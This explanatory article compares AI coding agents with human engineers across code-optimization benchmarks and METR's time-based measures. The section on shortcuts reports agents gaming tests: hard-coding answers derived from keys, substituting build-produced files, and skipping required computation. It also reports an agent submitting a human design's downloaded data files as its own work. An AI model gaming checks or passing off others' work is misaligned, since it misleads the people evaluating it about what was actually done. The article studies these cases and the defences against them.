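The old commits come from public projects, so a model may have seen the developer's solution during training. A model trained on a recent copy of NumPy has seen the faster functions even if it never saw the commits that introduced them. This contamination favors the agent and especially distorts conclusions about breadth, because we can't tell from the score whether the model remembered the patch or recognized which technique fits. An agent with internet access could also look up the patch during the test. Sarıkayak and colleagues turned off web search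 for this or a similar reason.

In 2025, Shetty and colleagues argued that contamination was not yet a concern, because models that had memorized the solutions would have scored higher. That was reasonable when models scored 5%, but a score of 44% no longer rules out memorization. They also argued that a model must be doing more than remembering if it substantially outperforms the developer. This is true, but GSO's main score doesn't require a model to outperform the developer, since an exact copy of the developer's patch passes.

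Sehgal and colleagues tested for contamination by comparing agents' performance on tasks from before and after each model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. If remembering training data helped, agents should do worse on the later tasks.

| Model | More than 6 months before | 0–3 months before | 0–3 months after | More than 6 months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.09x | 1.00x | 1.09x | 1.05x |
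| GPT-5 | 1.17x | 0.99x | 1.04x | 1.05x |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.11x | 1.02x | 1.05x | 1.03x |

Sehgal and colleagues see no consistent drop and conclude that data leakage has little effect. But all three models did better on the oldest tasks than on the newest, as one would expect if they had seen the older solutions many times and the recent ones rarely. However, all three also did better just after the cutoff than just before it, which memory can't explain. The sample is small, with 108 tasks divided among six periods. The comparison also uses the agents' raw speedups. If older tasks offered larger gains, agents would do better on them without remembering anything. Comparing each speedup with the expert's would help correct for this.

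In FormulaCode, agents came closest to the experts on projects of middling popularity and did worst on the second most popular fifth of projects. If agents succeeded mainly by remembering code, one might also expect them to do best on the most popular projects, whose code appears most often on the internet.

New tasks are the best protection against memorized answers, and Sehgal and colleagues add some every month. Scores on GSO have risen from under 5% to 44%. It will remain unclear how much of that rise comes from better engineering rather than memorization until someone tests the 2026 models on commits made after their training cutoffs.

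## Whole programs improved over several hours

Every task in GSO is based on a speedup that a developer once achieved, so the code is known to have room for improvement. An engineer asked to speed up an ocean model has a working program and perhaps a day to work on it, but no guarantee that it can be made faster. Several benchmarks from 2026 put agents in roughly this position.

### Thirty-two scientific programs

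Accelerate Bench, which appeared in November 2026, consists of 32 scientific programs and gives an agent eight hours for each. Liu and colleagues drew them from six supercomputing competitions, in which teams tune programs that simulate molecules, oceans or air flow, or assemble genomes from short fragments. The competition workloads typically occupy a cluster of computers for hours. Liu and colleagues shrank them to run on four or eight processor cores so that an agent could change and test a program many times within its eight hours.

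One task uses SU2, a program that calculates how air flows around a wing. The agent may rewrite the solver or change the compiler settings, but the program must still complete all 250 steps and write five full snapshots of the flow. The agent can run a public test without limit, which rebuilds the program, runs it on a few inputs and reports whether the output is correct. When the run ends, a separate verifier times the final program on hidden inputs, which for this task use different air speeds and wing angles. In many tasks the hidden inputs are also larger than the public ones, so a trick that works only on small inputs scores lower.

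The measured time covers the whole job, so how much an agent gains by speeding up one part depends on that part's share of the total. If one routine takes 30 of a program's 100 seconds, making that routine ten times faster cuts the total to 73 seconds, a speedup of only 1.37x.

The reward for each task is the share of runtime saved, or zero if the program is incorrect or slower. An agent's score is its average reward over the 32 tasks. The table shows the top four of the 16 agents and the one ranked last.

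| Agent | Score | Tasks at 1.25x or more | Tasks at 2x or more | Tasks at 10x or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.4% | 32 | 23 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.4% | 27 | 22 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.2% | 25 | 16 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.2% | 24 | 17 | 3 |
| Hy3 | 25.5% | 12 | 9 | 3 |

The agents rarely broke the programs. Of the 512 final versions, 472 (92%) passed every correctness check. The agents differed mainly in how much faster they made the programs. Each of the two Claude agents at least doubled the speed on 22 or more tasks, while each of the other fourteen did so on 8 to 17. Of the correct programs those fourteen produced, 125 (30%) were less than 1.25 times as fast as the original.

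Small differences in the ranking mean little, because each agent had only one scored run per task. Across three runs of the whole benchmark, GPT-6 Astra's score had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, more than the gap between it and GPT-6.1 Sol. Sonnet 5.5's 18-point lead over Sol is much too large to be explained by this run-to-run variation.

None of these numbers compares an agent with a person. Experienced competition finalists reviewed the tasks, but Liu and colleagues report no human team's time on the same workloads. Times from the original competitions aren't comparable, because the inputs and machines were different. A score of 67.4% might be well above or well below what a team of finalists would reach in eight hours. PerfRace, a set of 100 real projects described in *BOXBOX* (2026), also scores agents by their speedup over the unmodified project, so its scores don't compare agents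 with people either.

Liu and colleagues did measure how much an engineer could gain from the most routine step, which is applying standard compiler and runtime settings without changing the source code. Their recipe of settings, fixed in advance, scored 3.85%. It exceeded 1.25x on only one task, the molecular simulator GROMACS, where it reached 2.23x. GPT-6 Astra's three runs on GROMACS reached between 2.18x and 2.21x, so eight hours of work gained no more than the recipe. But on a program that simulates quantum circuits, where the settings gained nothing, Astra's versions were between 7.9 and 11.5 times as fast as the original. Most of what the leading agents achieved therefore required changes to the code.

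### Changes that depend on each other

Liu and colleagues studied what agents do with their eight hours, using 480 runs on an earlier version of the benchmark. None of the five agents was built on a Claude or GPT model, so the findings may not apply to the leading agents. A language model labeled the techniques in 476 of the final programs. In 225 of them, the agent had changed the computation or reused earlier results. In 132, it had used parallel processing or vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. Only 40 programs, or 8%, included any tuning of the compiler or build settings.

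This looks like a blind spot, since an engineer would normally try the compiler settings early. Results from the fixed recipe suggest that skipping them makes little difference on most of these tasks. On eight tasks, the recipe's strongest optimization setting even made the program fail its checks, because it changed the numerical results too much.

Settings matter more in combination. In one run, an agent changed only GROMACS's build and runtime settings. Liu and colleagues ran the unchanged source code under four combinations of settings. With a newer set of vector instructions and four threads, it ran at 2.12 times the original speed. With the same instructions and one thread, it ran at 0.71 times the original speed, and the worst combination ran at 0.29 times.

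Changes to the code can depend on each other in the same way. The quantum-circuit program starts a new process for each circuit, and every process first loads some large software libraries. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made two changes that mattered. It sent more circuits to a fast, exact simulator that doesn't need those libraries, and it postponed loading the libraries until the program called them.

Liu and colleagues then switched the changes on and off separately. On its own, postponing the loading made the program only 1.01 times as fast, because the program still called the libraries later. Once the fast simulator was in place, the same change made the program 6.4 times as fast, because it no longer had to load the libraries at all. The two changes together gave a speedup of about 9.6x, which implies about 1.5x for the fast simulator alone.

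An improver that tests one change at a time and keeps only those that clearly help could easily discard the postponed loading. It would then stop at 1.5x and miss most of the possible gain. An engineer who saw in a profile that loading took most of the runtime would have a reason to keep looking for a way to avoid it. An agent can read the same profile, but it has to recognize that the two changes work together before it discards one.

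Other dependencies were more mundane. One agent optimized a matrix routine, compared the executable files from before and after, and found them identical because the program called a different routine. Another agent's parallel version of a fluid simulation ran for 11 minutes because it started a thread for each of the 192 processors visible on the host machine. With four threads, it finished in 1.5 seconds. Liu and colleagues estimate from a reviewed sample that 52% of the runs (with an interval from 41% to 63%) met a dependency that affected the speed or correctness of an optimization.

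Runs in which agents measured the program's speed produced faster programs more often, but the measurement may not be the reason. Among runs with no timing or profiling, 11.5% produced a correct program at least 1.25 times as fast, compared with 37.1% of runs that timed the program and 44.6% of runs that also profiled it. But agents measured more often on some tasks than on others, and some models measured more than others. After adjusting for both, Liu and colleagues found that runs with timing earned only 4.4 points more reward than runs without any measurement, and the interval around that figure includes zero. Hy3 spent the largest share of its late steps on testing and reached the 1.25x speedup least often.

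### Deleting a paper's contribution

Unlike Accelerate Bench, *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the agent's program with an expert's. It takes the code that researchers released with a published paper, deletes the part that implements the paper's main idea, and uses that part as the expert reference. The agent gets the rest of the repository and has five hours to write a replacement, without internet access. Of the 48 tasks, 47 come from papers in fields such as databases, cryptography and robotics, with a few papers supplying more than one task. The other is an original code-breaking challenge.

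The agent may submit a patch at any time. It then learns how many development workloads meet each threshold, but not how well the authors' code did. At the end it names one patch as final, and the judge runs that patch on workloads the agent has not seen. A run passes only if the patch meets the threshold for every metric on all of these unseen workloads.

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks (58%), and each of the other eleven agents passed fewer than half. On 16 tasks, no agent passed.

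The rule makes passing much harder than beating the authors' overall score. One task concerns SVG-EAR, a method that speeds up video generation by computing some parts of the model's work exactly and estimating the rest. To pass, a patch must run in at most 96% of the time the authors' code takes and stay within narrow limits on three measures of image quality. GPT-6 Astra kept the authors' general design but regularly measured the error of the estimates instead of predicting it. Its version was faster than the authors' on every hidden clip, and its videos were closer to those from the full computation on average. It still failed because two clips missed a quality limit. Across the benchmark, most runs that beat the authors' overall score failed the task in a similar way.

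A pass can also hide how good an idea was. QuarterPIR is a method for looking up an entry in a database without revealing to the server which one. In its authors' version, each reply contains the answer plus one extra value for every group of entries in the database. The client needs only one of these values, which it uses to update its records after the previous lookup. It can't ask for that value alone, because the server could then work out where the previous lookup had been.

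The agent built on Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced the whole list of values with two checksums, which are enough however many groups there are. To illustrate with ordinary numbers, suppose four groups have the values 5, 8, 3 and 9, and the client knows all of them except x, the value of group 2, and y, the value of group 4. The server sends the sum of all four values, 25, and the sum of each value multiplied by its group number, 5 + 16 + 9 + 36 = 66. The client subtracts what it knows and is left with x + y = 17 and 2x + 4y = 52, so x is 8 and y is 9. The server sends the same two sums whichever value the client wants, so they don't reveal that choice to the server.

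Some disk arrays use the same construction to rebuild two failed disks. The agent recognized that this existing technique from data storage solved a problem in cryptography, which is the skill that breadth is meant to capture. Most agents passed this task, but no other passing run shrank the messages by nearly as much. All passes count equally, and GPT-6.1 Sol received a slightly higher final score for a much smaller saving. Mang and colleagues noticed the agent's idea only by reading the patches.

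### A second test with a much higher success rate

The same model does considerably better in EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026). Agents received a working program for each of 100 scientific coding tasks and had up to 12 hours to edit or replace it, using development data as a guide. The final score came from hidden test cases. Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol on 81, GLM-5.3 on 67 and Grok 4.7 on 61.

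This result needs more caution than the one from FrontierCS 2. EconoTimes doesn't name the test or the researchers behind it, or explain who wrote the expert solutions and how long the work took. It's also unclear how many tasks were scored on a program's speed rather than, for example, the accuracy of its predictions. Each system had one run per task.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 28-point gap between Opus 5.5's success rates of 58% and 86%. If both sets of tasks were random samples, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 16 points between sets of this size. The tests' different rules for success probably explain a good part of the gap. In the 100-task test, Opus 5.5 had to beat the expert on one score per task, while in FrontierCS 2 it failed a task if it missed a single threshold. A patch with a 95% chance of passing each of 12 independent checks would pass all of them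 only 54% of the time.

The number of wins also depends on the required margin. Opus 5.5 beat the expert by more than five points on 72 of the 100 tasks, so a slightly stricter rule would have removed 14 of its wins. *NatureBench*, which takes 90 machine-learning tasks from papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, is an even clearer example.

| Test | Time limit | What counts as a success | Highest rate for any agent |
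|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCS 2 | 5 hours | Every threshold met on every hidden workload | 58% |
| 100 scientific tasks | Up to 12 hours | A higher score than the expert solution | 86% |
| NatureBench | 4 hours | At least the published result | 47.8% |
| NatureBench | 4 hours | More than 10% better than the published result | 17.8% |

On the same 90 tasks, raising the performance threshold by 10% cuts the best success rate by almost two thirds, so a claim that an agent beats experts on some percentage of tasks means little without the margin.

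The starting points differ as well. An agent in the 100-task test began with a working program and could submit a small improvement to it. An agent in FrontierCS 2 began with a program whose central method had been removed, and had to write that method before it could improve anything. It also had less than half the time. The references may differ most of all, since researchers often spend months on the code for a systems paper, while an "expert solution" written for a benchmark might take a few days. EconoTimes doesn't give enough information to settle this.

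### Beating the code and beating its authors

Opus 5.5's 28 passes do not necessarily mean that it optimizes code better than the research teams. Researchers often release the first working version of a new idea, and like the developers behind GSO's patches, they may have stopped optimizing once it was good enough. They also had to find the problem and invent a method for it, while the agent received the problem, the workloads and sometimes part of the design. In the SVG-EAR task, for example, the repository still declares and calls the deleted functions, so the agent can see what pieces the researchers' solution had. The papers may also have been in the models' training data, but reproducing the researchers' code exactly would not be enough to pass SVG-EAR, which requires a solution 4% faster than theirs.

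Authors also pursue goals the benchmark leaves out. BBQ is a circuit that decides which waiting packet a network device sends next. It keeps the packets' priorities in a tree, with a counter for each branch. In the authors' design, the slowest step begins by reading a counter from memory and checking whether the previous operation has just changed it. Opus 5.5 moved all the counters out of memory into registers, which the circuit can update at once. The model's circuit was the fastest of the three that passed and received the highest final score.

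On the largest tree in the test, it also took up more of the chip than either of the other passing circuits. It can't serve trees as large as those the authors designed BBQ for, so an engineer who needed those trees would have rejected it. Gemini 4 Argon's circuit kept the counters in memory and did the check during the read. It was faster than the authors' circuit and about the same size, so it comes closer to beating the authors at what they set out to do, although its final score was lower.

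A direct contest would give the programs' authors another five hours, with the same thresholds and feedback as the agent. Some of them would probably gain a few percent in an afternoon, which might be enough to win where the agent's margin was small. Others might already have run out of ideas. Mang and colleagues measured only the released code, so their results don't show how often the programs' authors would win.

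Someone who just wants faster code may not care much whether the researchers who published it could have made the same improvements. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, puts the cost of the top models at roughly $17 to $40 per task. If an agent can improve on published code more than half the time at that price, it is worth trying. Users still have to check what the benchmark didn't measure, such as the size of the circuit.

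### Longer runs on AI infrastructure

Five hours may be too short to show what an agent can do. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 12 to 24 hours for each of 25 tasks in AI infrastructure, the hardware and software for training and running AI models. Some tasks involve a single operation on a GPU, and others involve a complete training or serving system. If an agent tried to finish early, the harness prompted it to continue.

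In 135 of the 150 runs, the agent improved its best score in the second half of the time, though some of these gains were tiny. In 51 runs, the agent improved its best score after at least a quarter of its time had passed without progress, and in 29 of these the gain exceeded 1%. On one task, the score of Qwen 3.8 Flash stayed at 6.05 for almost seven hours before it rose to 8.58.

Which model led also depended on how long the models had worked. GPT-6 Astra was ahead overall after a quarter of the time, but Claude Opus 5.5 had overtaken it by the halfway point. At the end, Opus led on 17 of the 25 tasks and Astra on six.

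Cui and Ma found another sign that agents stop too soon. In eight trials, they let an agent finish, had it summarize what it had tried, and gave the summary and the improved program to a fresh session. The second session improved the result every time, by between 2% and 148%. They did not test whether a longer first session would have done as well, so the gains may have come from the extra time rather than the fresh start.

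Hu and colleagues compare one agent's solution in detail with a human design. When a model generates a long video, it keeps intermediate results from earlier frames in a KV cache, which can fill much of a GPU's memory. The human-designed program groups similar entries and stores the remaining differences with fewer bits, one value at a time. Opus 5.5 transformed these differences with principal component analysis, which concentrates most of the variation in a few numbers, then rounded the results and stored them using short codes for common values and longer codes for rare ones.

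This raised the average compression from 6.82x to 19.86x. A 60-gigabyte cache would shrink to about 8.8 gigabytes with the human program and 3.0 with the agent's. Image quality also improved on every measure that Hu and colleagues report. Image formats such as JPEG are based on the same combination of a transform, rounding and variable-length codes, so the agent again applied a well-known technique in a new place. The smaller cache saves memory, but the additional coding takes computing time, so the video won't necessarily be ready sooner.

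Infrathon is more lenient than FrontierCS 2 in that an agent sees its score on the private tests after each accepted submission, and Hu and colleagues report the best score of the run. With more than 20 submissions, an agent can begin to fit those tests. This is unlikely to explain a nearly threefold advantage in compression, but it could explain a 2% lead. On a task that measures how quickly a server handles many agents at once, Qwen 3.8 Flash reached 154.33 steps per minute and Opus 5.5 reached 151.17, which is best read as a tie.

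### Shortcuts and how to catch them

If an agent makes a program run a hundred times faster, it may have found a much better algorithm, or the program may no longer do the work. Cui and Ma published PERFOPT-Bench in July 2026 partly to tell these cases apart. The benchmark has 12 C programs with a median length of about 15,000 lines. An automated pipeline inserted performance problems into them, and seven combinations of model and agent software tried to speed the programs up.

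Hidden tests check the new program's answers, and the evaluator times the old and new versions repeatedly so that one lucky measurement is less likely to be mistaken for an improvement. These checks catch broken programs and some false gains, but a program can pass them and still be useless outside the benchmark.

Suppose a test stores the value 1 under the key "item1", 2 under "item2" and so on, and then times how quickly the program finds them. An agent that reads the test can make the lookup function return the number at the end of the key without searching at all. Every answer is correct, and the function will also pass a hidden test that follows the same pattern, but it would return nonsense for a real customer list. Cui and Ma later added an instruction that forbids deriving a value from its key.

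To catch such programs, an automated screen first flagged suspicious results. A performance expert then read the code and the record of what the agent had done. In one typical case, the agent had studied how the test ran the program and rewritten the program to fit that procedure.

The audit rejected seven results that would otherwise have counted, including speedups of 107.9x, 110x and 492.8x. The 110x speedup was on a climate model, for which the agent had substituted a file produced by the build. Cui and Ma discarded this result, and no valid one replaced it. In the other six cases, the agents tried again under stricter rules, and their new results ranged from 1.0x to 13.1x.

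An agent that takes a shortcut may still be capable of a real improvement. On a program that solves large systems of equations, agents built on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 both produced the expected answers without properly computing them. When they had to compute the answers properly, the GPT-5.5 agent still made the program 13.1 times as fast, while Kimi's version was no faster than the original. The rejected speedups from their shortcuts did not indicate this difference.

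Six of the seven rejected results came from agents built on GPT-5.5. Cui and Ma suggest that a capable agent may simply search more aggressively and find more of the shortcuts that the benchmark's designers overlooked. Their audit was too limited to establish how often each model cheats, because a single expert reviewed only the suspicious cases, and a shortcut that turned an honest 3x improvement into 5x would not have looked suspicious.

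A single run is also unreliable, even when its result has been audited. On one of the 12 programs, a data engine, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code achieved a verified speedup of 23.2x in the main experiment. In the trial with fresh sessions, the same agent started twice more on that program, and its first sessions reached only 1.65x and 2.39x. A comparison between that agent and an engineer could reach opposite conclusions depending on which run was used.

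Missing results can also distort the averages. The agent built on GLM-5.1 has the highest geometric mean in PERFOPT-Bench, 9.9x, although it did not come first on any task. Its average leaves out two programs for which it has no valid result, and no other agent exceeded 2.3x on either. Claude Opus 4.7, in the same agent software, averages 10.3x over the ten programs that GLM-5.1 completed, compared with 7.4x over all twelve.

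Liu and colleagues tested their defenses against cheating by writing eight invalid programs for two Accelerate Bench tasks. One solved only the first of two required problems, and another stopped a calculation after a single step. The verifier rejected all eight. Four of them, which broke a text-generation program in subtle ways, had passed older tests that checked only one component. Checking the whole program's output therefore catches more than checking its parts. The experiment covers only tricks the researchers thought of, and agents may find others.

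Infrathon adds a language model reviewer that reads each submission before scoring and can refuse to pass it on to the private tests. In the video task, Opus 5.5 at one point downloaded the human-designed program's data files and submitted them as its own work. The reviewer rejected that submission, and the agent later developed the better method described above. FrontierCS 2 prevents this particular shortcut by cutting off the internet.

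Checks alone cannot settle how much specialization is fair. One Accelerate Bench task is based on HPCG, a supercomputer test that solves a large system of equations by repeated approximation. The structure of this task's equations also allows a direct solution, and GPT-6 Astra's versions ran between 28.9 and 36.7 times as fast as the original. Liu and colleagues count such a program as valid because their rules allow a different solver and the verifier checks the complete solution. They also point out that the task is not the official HPCG test.

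An engineer would face the same question. If her company solves these particular equations every night, using their structure is good engineering because the company gets its answers about thirty times faster. If the program is supposed to show how a machine handles equations in general, the same change defeats its purpose. Cui and Ma propose replacing the test data with equivalent data and checking whether the gain remains. The direct solver would pass if the new equations had the same structure, but the function that reads its answer from the name would fail if the names changed.

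## Timed experiments and human time estimates

Benchmarks that score agents against an expert's code rarely record how long the expert worked, so they can't be used to compare speed. Contests allow that comparison because they time everyone in the same way. Outside contests, few studies have timed people, and these studies have become harder to run as programmers have grown used to working with AI.

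### Short and long budgets

RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that Wijk and colleagues released in November 2024, compared the scores of people and agents under increasing time limits. According to METR's summary, agents scored higher than people when the limit was short but lower when it was long. PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark, showed the same reversal.

Those agents ran on much weaker models than today's, so the time budgets at which people overtook them are of little interest now. The reversal still matters because it confirms that, in practice, whether people or agents produce better work can depend on how much time they have.

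To find the time budget at which the lead changes between models and humans, researchers need human scores at several budgets. According to METR, most benchmarks of AI research skills report no human baseline, or only one score after 8 or 40 hours. A single score can't show whether the people were still improving when their time ran out.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) contains another incomplete comparison. Claude Mythos Preview made a piece of model-training code about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs an estimated four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The model's finished program therefore runs about 13 times as fast as a program with a 4x speedup, but this doesn't mean that the model works 13 times as fast as the person.

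Comparing working speeds requires knowing how long the model and the person each took to reach the same level of quality. If the model passed 4x after half an hour, for example, it reached that level 8 to 16 times as fast as a person who needed four to eight hours. The figures of 52x and four to eight hours don't include the time the model took to reach 4x or the time a person would need to reach 52x.

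### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that uses the agent's whole curve. An agent's *expenditure horizon* on a problem is the budget at which the agent and human engineers achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more improvement than human engineers would with a smaller budget, and less with a larger one.

Let G(x) be the percentage by which the agent has improved the program after spending x dollars, and let c be what people cost per percent of improvement. The horizon H is then the budget at which

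G(H) = H / c

For example, suppose people cost $2,000 for each 1% improvement. An agent achieves a 1% improvement with its first $500 and another 0.5% by the time it has spent $2,000 in total, then makes no more progress. People would achieve only 1% for $2,000 and would match the agent's 1.5% at $3,000, so the agent's horizon is $3,000.

The agent saves $1,500, not $3,000. Its first percent costs $500 instead of the $2,000 people would charge. The next half percent costs $1,500 with the agent but only $1,000 with people, so a sensible manager would switch to people after spending the first $500 on the agent. METR calls the $1,500 the cost saving and considers it closer to the agent's economic value, but harder to estimate.

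METR measures budgets in dollars rather than hours because an agent can run dozens of experiments at once, and those experiments can cost more than the model itself.

### What one percent costs a person

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Contestants may change almost anything about the training recipe. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 90 seconds.

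To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records. They remembered spending about 140 hours on these records, which produced a combined improvement of 9.8%. That is roughly 14 hours per percent. METR also used a language model to estimate the effort behind every record from the code and the discussions around it. After METR corrected them based on the interviews, these estimates came to about 16 hours per percent. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per percent, which METR rounded to $2,500.

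Most of those hours went into ideas that failed. One contestant tinkered for about 20 hours before the first sign of success on a single record, whereas coding a good idea was usually quick and once took ten minutes. On a problem like this, a model that only writes code faster would save an engineer little time, because most of the work is looking for something that works.

The true cost of a percent is probably higher than $2,500, because METR left out about 500 hours that one of the two contestants spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. That adds about 28 hours to each of that person's 18 records, compared with an average of 23 hours for the six records in the interviews. METR also left out computing costs, but these make less difference, since each contestant spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on all their records.

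### What the agents achieved

METR then ran six models on the record program from March 2026, which trained the model in 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 processors for experiments. In most runs, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost.

Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of small changes will see some apparent gains by chance. METR therefore ran each supposed improvement at least 40 more times. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 finished with a real improvement of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 with about 1%, equivalent to one or two typical human contributions.

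At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced an improvement of about 4%. So on large budgets, people were well ahead of even the better of the two newest models.

At the budget where the two sides were equal, the agent also does not seem to have been dramatically faster, although it had 32 processors and the contestants mostly experimented on one. If Opus 4.8 spent its money at an even rate, it had used up that budget, $3,300, after about 40 hours. The same sum pays for 22 hours of human work, or nearly three working days.

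These horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

| Assumed human cost of 1% | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If people cost $1,000 per percent instead of $2,500, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to less than a twentieth of its value, and GPT-5.5 ranks above it. METR argues that the ranking of models is roughly stable, which is true at the two higher costs. The dollar figures are too uncertain to show that an agent is worth exactly $3,300 of an engineer's time.

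Some of the agents' improvements were also of poor quality. METR asked the competition's maintainer which changes the project would accept. The acceptable changes accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, or gains of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. One rejected change simply continued training until the accuracy reached the target. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's overhaul of the code that feeds data to the processors, which the model had found to be inefficient by examining its own timing logs. But the agents mostly adjusted settings, which is less likely to help with other models than the design changes that people often contribute.

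METR explains the shape of the results with what it calls an apple-picking model, in which an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement and its first run takes most of them. Even if an agent beats a person with $1,000, running it twice would therefore not double the gain. In this model, years of earlier work by people don't put the agent at a disadvantage relative to people, but earlier work by agents does. The March 2026 program already included at least one record set by an AI.

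Starting from an older program avoids that problem, but the models may have trained on later solutions. METR found that this had happened when it started agents from a record of about five minutes. No starting point in a public competition is likely to avoid both problems completely. Models have improved since these runs, and METR (2026) included a budget-limited version of the speedrun in its tests of Claude Opus 5.5.

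### How long agents keep working

METR's harness had to prompt the agents to continue because they often declared themselves finished before they had tried very hard. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured this tendency on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks. They range from exam questions to office work and programming, and include ten optimization problems from past AtCoder contests. The researchers removed the benchmarks' own time limits and gave each agent three separate attempts, asking it to work for a different length of time in each. The longest requested time was typically 16 times the shortest.

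| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median working time when nobody requests a duration | 13 min | 6 min | 10 min |
| Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Increase in working time when the request is 16 times as long | 1.9x | 5.0x | 12.1x |

When asked to work for the longest period tested on each task, Fable 5.1 stopped early in 89% of runs, typically after about 30% of the requested time. The requested time affected how long it worked much more on open-ended tasks. Across those tasks, the relationship Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found implies that asking Fable to work 16 times as long made it work about eight times as long. On one contest problem, requests for 10, 40 and 150 minutes led to runs of 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes.

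An agent can end on time without using all the time it had. The researchers read the records of 49 runs in which Astra ended on time on tasks that required tools. In 11, the agent was still doing productive work near the end. In 24, it was checking its earlier work. In the other 14, it appeared to have finished and then put itself to sleep until the time was up.

A time limit is a poor measure of how long an agent worked. If a benchmark allows eight hours and the agent stops after twenty minutes, its score reflects twenty minutes of work. Comparing that score with an engineer's result from a full working day may understate the agent's ability, and it hides how quickly the agent got its result. Researchers can separate ability from speed only by recording when each improvement appeared.

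Forcing agents to work longer would not always help. Nearly two thirds of the tasks had the same score on the longest and shortest requests, and only about a quarter had a higher score on the longest. But these figures come from a mixture of tasks, and some, such as exam questions, can't be improved once the answer is correct. On Infrathon's 12- to 24-hour optimization tasks, 90% of runs were still improving in the second half. An engineer comparing herself with an agent at speeding up a slow program is more likely to see this continued improvement than an unchanged score.

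### Human hours as a measure of difficulty

METR is better known for another measure based on human working time. It paid programmers to complete a set of software tasks, recorded how long they took, and gave the same tasks to models. Understanding AI describes one task, which was to speed up a financial simulation by writing code for a graphics processor without changing what the simulation does. This took people about eight hours.

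A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a logistic curve, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes people, p(t) is the model's chance of success, h is the horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of eight hours and β = 1, the model succeeds on half of the eight-hour tasks and 80% of the two-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is two hours. Reporting only the eight-hour horizon can therefore make the model seem more reliable than it is.

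By this measure, GPT-2 could handle tasks that take people about two seconds, and GPT-5 tasks that take them about three hours. The measure uses human time only to rank tasks by difficulty, so GPT-5 may take ten minutes or all night on a three-hour task. METR lists as a limitation that the method doesn't fully specify how much time, money or computing power the model may use. The method also scores each task as a success or a failure, so a program that is 3.9 times as fast may count the same as one that doesn't run.

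The measure is also running out of hard tasks. In its May 2026 tracker, METR called results above 16 hours unreliable with its existing task set. If a model succeeds on nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate would drop to half. Longer tasks would help, but doubling their length doubles what METR has to pay people to complete them as a baseline. The full title of a later METR review of public models, which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also mentions the growing difficulty of measuring them.

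Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR acknowledges part of the first criticism, for example that all its tasks are scored automatically and none involves working with other agents. Automatic scoring is less of a problem for optimization, because engineers normally time their code and test its correctness anyway. The sample of people matters more. If the programmers were unfamiliar with graphics processors, their eight hours for the financial simulation may be a poor estimate for a specialist, who might need only two.

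### Developers who won't work without AI

METR's trials with software developers measured working time in ordinary projects rather than on prepared tasks. Developers could use AI on some tasks but not others, so the trials don't directly compare a model with an engineer. But they provide some of the best recent data on how long skilled people take without AI.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports the first trial, which used AI tools available from February to June 2025. The sixteen participants worked on mature projects they knew well. They listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, calls this trial the first independent randomized one among the works it covers.

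Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. This surprised many people who had read about large gains, but the trial had only sixteen developers, and another could easily have come out differently. A reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, assumes that the effect of AI varies between settings as much as effects in medical and economic trials do. If so, results from repeated trials could plausibly range from 55% less time to 193% more.

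METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks now took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures very weak evidence about the size of the gain, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, which METR attributes partly to a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks on which METR didn't allow AI.

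One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Such choices can greatly reduce the measured time saving. Suppose a developer has five tasks that each take 10 hours alone and 9 with AI, and another five that each take 20 hours alone and 2 with AI. Across all ten, AI would cut the total from 150 hours to 55, a saving of 63%. If she submits only the first five, the measured saving would be 10%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low.

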